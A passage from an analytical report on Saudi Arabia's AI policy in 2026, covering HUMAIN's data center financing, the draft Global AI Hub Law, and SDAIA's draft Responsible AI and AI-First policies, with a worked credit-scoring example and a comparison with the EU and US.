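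The US has since upgraded the United Arab Emirates' export status, and the country's main AI company, G42, can buy advanced chips without a license until 2027. Saudi Arabia did not have this status in September 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. For now, US export policy probably limits HUMAIN's growth more than any Saudi AI rule does.

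### War and tighter budgets

In March 2026, during the war between the US and Iran, drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS had to move customers' work to other regions. HUMAIN says its timetable has not changed, but the strikes weaken the case for storing critical data in the Gulf, because legal immunity that can keep Saudi police out of a data center does not protect it from drones.

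DGA Group says the conflict also worsened existing pressure on the Saudi budget. PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. HUMAIN is preparing to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 and is seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data center fund.

HUMAIN still borrows from the state. In November 2026 it signed loans of up to $667 million with Infra, the National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 MW, and $373 million is for power connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. The state is therefore financing far more power capacity than the first chips will use. That makes sense if power connections take longer to build than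 data centers, but HUMAIN will have to find customers for the remaining capacity.

### The official argument

Saudi officials argue that legal guarantees will attract data centers, and that data centers will help the economy grow beyond oil. Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies, according to Reed Smith. CST (2025) said in its consultation notice that the law would help create a legal environment that "attracts quality investments in technology", and listed "fostering investment in data and AI services to drive market growth" among the law's aims.

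In 2026 ministers kept the goal of making the kingdom a hub but talked more about money and computing. In February, Communications Minister Abdullah Alswaha said the kingdom was becoming a global AI hub by investing in "computing and capital", according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026). Arab News' *Saudi cabinet backs PIF strategy, approves tax pact and cross-border deals* reported that, after a cabinet meeting in April, a minister cited the kingdom's first place in a UN agency's digital readiness ranking as proof that it was "an attractive destination for investment and innovation". Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) does not list law among the attractions in its title. These brief statements are consistent with the hub law's slow progress but do not prove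 that officials have lost interest in it.

### Do investors come for the law?

Several of the largest investments came before the draft law. Amazon announced its $5.3 billion Saudi cloud region in March 2024 (ServerNews, *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб*, 2026), more than a year earlier. At a technology conference in early 2025, the data center company DataVolt agreed to a $5 billion project with Neom, and Alfanar committed $1.4 billion to four data centers.

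These projects may not be a fair test of the law, because the draft is meant to attract foreign data and a data center that serves Saudi customers does not need foreign law. Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley, told Computer Weekly that the largest cloud companies need the law to bring data into the kingdom for AI. But foreign customers have started to sign up without it, including Nebius and an unnamed US customer, which is due to take 50 MW of the October expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Private contracts may give them enough protection, or their work may involve little sensitive data.

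Investors and advisers more often mention power, capital and local demand. Stephen Beard, who arranges data center deals at the property firm Knight Frank, pointed to a large and growing population and to power costs 20% lower than in the UK. Alvarez & Marsal lists three sources of demand: cheap power for AI, large cloud companies' preference for leasing in new markets, and a cloud-first policy for public bodies.

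Law does play a part in that last source, because rules on data sovereignty and personal data support the policy. But these rules attract data centers by encouraging Saudi data to stay in the country, whereas the hub law would attract them by allowing foreign data to be exempt from Saudi law. So the evidence that restrictions bring investment is better than the evidence that exemptions do.

HUMAIN also plans to pay for some of its demand through a $10 billion venture fund, which Amin says will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. HUMAIN would have less reason to set that condition if legal guarantees and cheap power were enough to attract these companies.

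Lawyers disagree about how much the guarantees would be worth. Munir Suboh of Taylor Wessing in Riyadh thinks the law would give the kingdom an "unprecedented advantage" over countries that hesitate to give up jurisdiction. Ghosh, Wade and Brown are more cautious in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, saying that data embassies depend on strong international agreements and on the host's commitment to respect them. They also ask how rules for particular industries would apply, for example when a bank outsources a critical function to a hub.

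Beard called the draft "optically a fantastic move" but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" The cabinet could withdraw a hub's protection on national security grounds, and the published summaries of the draft mention no independent body that could review the decision. No Saudi hub exists under the law yet, so nobody has tested the law's immunities in a dispute.

Critics of the Saudi government also face the risk that the state would obtain data without using legal channels. Computer Weekly reported that a court had ordered Saudi Arabia to pay £3 million to a dissident in the UK targeted with Pegasus spyware. The hub law would limit what Saudi officials could lawfully demand from a data center, but a customer worried about covert access would also need technical protection, such as encryption with keys kept outside the kingdom.

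## Draft binding rules and the push for AI use in 2026

The Saudi cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence on March 10. SDAIA then consulted on two draft policies. The AI-First Policy would have government agencies consider AI by default. The Responsible AI Policy would ban some AI systems and require SDAIA's approval before anyone releases a high-risk one. SDAIA does not appear to have issued a final version of either by early December.

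### The push for adoption

The Year of Artificial Intelligence creates no legal duties. DGA Group sees it as part of a government-wide shift in priorities and spending toward making the kingdom a global AI hub. Some of this work began before March. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), SDAIA broke ground in January on Hexagon, a government data center in Riyadh. Its planned capacity is 480 megawatts, slightly more than that of all the country's data centers in early 2026. SDAIA also started a program with 11 ministries to train public employees and signed agreements with 14 universities to teach AI to students of every subject.

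Middle East AI News cites a February index by the consultancy Public First that ranked Saudi Arabia first in the world for AI adoption in the public sector, with about two-thirds of government workers already using AI tools every day. The AI-First Policy would therefore probably affect the services agencies offer more than whether their staff use chatbots.

The draft would make AI the "default consideration" for public services and for agencies' own operations, according to DGA Group. This is a weaker duty than having to use AI by default. An agency replacing its permit system, for example, would presumably have to consider AI first but could still choose ordinary software. Agencies would also need AI governance structures, skilled staff, good data, national AI infrastructure, human oversight, data protection and cybersecurity. Wider government use would create customers for HUMAIN. The consultation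 on the draft closed on July 28.

Other measures encourage the use of data and AI more directly. SDAIA's Data Monetization Policy, issued on June 19, lets agencies earn revenue from licensed data products but bars them from selling raw government data. In July CST published a non-binding guide to help technology companies adopt AI.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA opened the consultation on the Responsible AI Policy on April 3 and closed it on May 3, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial* (2026), although DGA Group says it runs until June. The draft covers every government body, company, nonprofit and individual that develops, uses or publishes AI applications in the kingdom. Read literally, this scope includes anyone who uses a chatbot, so the policy's effect depends largely on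 how SDAIA sorts systems into risk tiers.

The risk tiers are critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible. The draft rules would ban the release of critical-risk systems and allow the release of high-risk systems only after SDAIA had received and accredited their safety reports and technical test results. SDAIA would publish a register of AI systems by risk level and respond to incident reports. It could order the suspension of critical or high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that broke the rules.

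The 2023 tiers were voluntary, but the draft gives SDAIA the final decision on high-risk systems. Published summaries do not list which uses count as critical or high-risk, or mention any fines. If the list is short, most companies would not need approval.

The duties would apply first to large companies and to organizations in high-risk sectors. SDAIA would also run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing and certifying systems. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) describes ethics labels, based on how mature an organization's compliance is, as a further incentive.

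The duty to register with SDAIA would cover only private-sector organizations, according to Digital Policy Alert. Government bodies would have to follow the rest of the policy, and SDAIA would judge their AI systems as well as its own.

### An example: a bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a large bank in Riyadh wants to use an AI model to score loan applicants, and SDAIA classes credit scoring as high-risk, as EU law does. The bank would be in the first phase because it is a large company.

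The bank would need an AI office that reports to SDAIA, an evaluator who reviews the system periodically, and at least one "protection representative" who monitors the system and applies safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert. It would also have to train its developers and other employees, and keep records throughout the system's life.

The model might also underrate self-employed women in small towns if most of the bank's past borrowers were salaried men in big cities. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft would require developers to reduce bias by using varied data sources and to build in features that help users understand the model's decisions. Developers, operators and users would all have to ensure that a system does not discriminate based on personal, social or cultural characteristics. Discrimination is hard to define for a credit model because, if repayment rates differ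 between two groups, the bank generally cannot give both groups the same approval rate and the same error rates. SDAIA would have to specify which kind of fairness it wants.

Developers would also have to watermark all AI outputs. That makes sense for images and text, but a credit score is only a number, and embedding a watermark could change its value. SDAIA could exempt such outputs or accept a label in the applicant's file instead.

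Before launch, the bank would register with SDAIA and receive a certificate, renewed every year. It could try the model in the sandbox. It would then send SDAIA its safety reports and test results and wait for a decision, for which the published summaries give no deadline. A long wait could make the model less accurate, because borrowers' circumstances change with the economy.

After launch, the bank would have to monitor the model continuously and send SDAIA periodic safety reports on its performance, incidents and fixes, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the bank found after six months that the model was rejecting far too many applicants from one region, it would have to document the problem and use the lessons in its improvement plan. SDAIA could also suspend the model, and the bank would then have to return to loan officers or an older system.

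It is unclear whether a retrained model would need new approval. If it did, a bank that retrains its model every month could spend much of the year waiting for SDAIA.

### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA has already published a separate National AI Risk Management Framework, which could help the bank prepare. LexisNexis (2026) dates the announcement to July 14, while Gowling WLG dates publication to April. The framework is meant for all public and private organizations, but SDAIA presented it as guidance, and DGA Group describes it as non-binding.

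The process has four phases. An organization defines the system and its permitted uses, identifies the risks, assesses and treats them, and keeps monitoring them after launch. Gowling WLG counts five phases because it separates assessment from treatment. It lists seven categories of risk:

- Bias, discrimination and harm
- Privacy and security
- Misinformation
- Harmful use, such as fraud or spying
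- Human-machine interaction, including relying too much on the system
- Socioeconomic and environmental effects
- Safety and limitations, such as poor reliability

Okaz gives a different list, closer to SDAIA's ethics principles, with separate categories for cybersecurity and for transparency.

To score each risk, the organization rates its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two numbers:

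| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

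If the bank estimates a 20% chance that its model will treat one group unfairly within a year, and rates the impact as high, the risk score is 9, which is high. Better data might cut the chance to 5% and the score to 6, which is medium. The bank could also avoid the risk by dropping the model, transfer part of the risk through contracts or insurance, or accept it within approved limits. It would then formally decide whether to launch the model, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

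The matrix is easy to use but coarse. A catastrophe with less than a 1% chance in a year scores 4, the same as a near-certain nuisance. SDAIA's definition of risk includes uncertainty about how a model will behave, but the formula has no separate term for it.

SDAIA's worked scenario covers a government agency whose staff use a large language model to draft memos, meeting summaries and internal reports. A person reviews every output, the system runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may not enter sensitive or classified information. The scenario lists eight risks, all rated medium. Gowling WLG sees this as a good demonstration of how to document an everyday tool. But eight medium ratings do little to help the agency decide which risk to tackle first.

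These scores apply to individual risks, but the draft policy's tiers apply to whole systems, so the bank couldn't assume medium scores would keep its model out of the high-risk tier.

The cybersecurity regulator is also drafting guidance. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *NCA Launches Public Consultation on “AI Cybersecurity Guidelines”* (2026) describes a draft that covers governance, defense, resilience and third-party risks. The draft also covers generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks on their own). Comments closed on August 5. DGA Group says the guidelines are non-binding but likely to influence later rules.

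### Comparison with the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act has similar duties for high-risk systems but often lets companies assess their own compliance. The provider of a credit-scoring model, for example, must manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight. The provider then assesses the model itself and registers it in an EU database, without waiting for a regulator's approval. Outside bodies check some other systems, including AI in certain medical devices. The Saudi draft is stricter on paper, since SDAIA would have to accept the evidence for every high-risk system before release.

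EU legislators have also postponed these duties, which are already law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that they now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Saudi duties are still a proposal, but if SDAIA adopts its draft soon, a bank in Riyadh could need approval for a credit model before a bank in Paris has to complete its self-assessment.

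The United States relies mainly on existing laws to govern AI. A bank there does not need an AI regulator's approval for a credit model, but federal lending law entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision. The US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* notice advised US AI companies to assess how a draft of SDAIA's risk framework might affect their Saudi operations.

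### A turn toward control, or reassurance for investors?

The draft Responsible AI Policy can be read as a sign that Saudi Arabia is turning toward control. It would let SDAIA keep a product off the market, whereas the 2023 Principles let it reward good conduct with a badge.

Business advisers mostly expect firmer rules. Access Partnership, a consultancy, says that no AI-specific law has "arrived overnight" but that AI governance increasingly matters in daily business decisions. It advises companies to respond before SDAIA finalizes the text. DGA Group expects binding rules to follow the voluntary ones eventually, and sees opportunities for firms that can sell AI governance and cybersecurity services to the government. Both firms advise companies on regulation, so they have some reason to stress the importance of regulation.

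SDAIA officials also emphasized governance more in September, when Riyadh hosted UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. According to SDAIA, its spokesman, Saeed Alshahrani, said the kingdom had moved from focusing only on adopting AI to helping develop frameworks for its ethics and governance. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, warned of the risks of letting AI systems make influential decisions without enough oversight.

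The rules may instead be meant to reassure investors and foreign partners, and may never bind anyone. Alghamdi also said at the forum that the aim was to match innovation with governance, not to slow innovation down. Abdulrahman Alhabib, a senior SDAIA adviser, described governance as the way to get the most benefit from AI while limiting its risks, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He said the kingdom had developed more than 12 governance tools. That number is weak evidence of control, because the Principles, the generative AI guidelines and the risk framework are all voluntary. Gowling WLG reports that the risk framework rests on the idea that good governance allows large-scale AI investment to proceed safely.

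Governance work also improves the kingdom's standing abroad. In February 2026 Saudi Arabia became the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a policy group hosted by the OECD, according to Indiplomacy. In August the cabinet approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a UNESCO-sponsored body in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). About 60 ministers and heads of delegation attended a closed session at the UNESCO forum, where Alghamdi called on countries to put their shared principles into practice, Hassan reported in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (2026). These steps place no new legal duties on Saudi companies or agencies.

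The draft's content supports the first reading, but its slow progress is also consistent with the second. Digital Policy Alert records no step after the consultation closed in May. The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) entry, dated September 8, lists the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development". According to the entry, later regulations and standards are expected to make the policy more enforceable, so even a final version might have little force at first.

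Earlier Saudi legislation gives mixed evidence on whether draft rules become binding. The PDPL did become binding, but only after the government delayed and loosened it, while the Global AI Hub Law has been a draft since April 2025.

SDAIA's conflict of interest would also grow if it adopted both policies, because a strict review of high-risk systems could delay its own push for AI in public services. It could avoid such delays by keeping the list of high-risk uses short.
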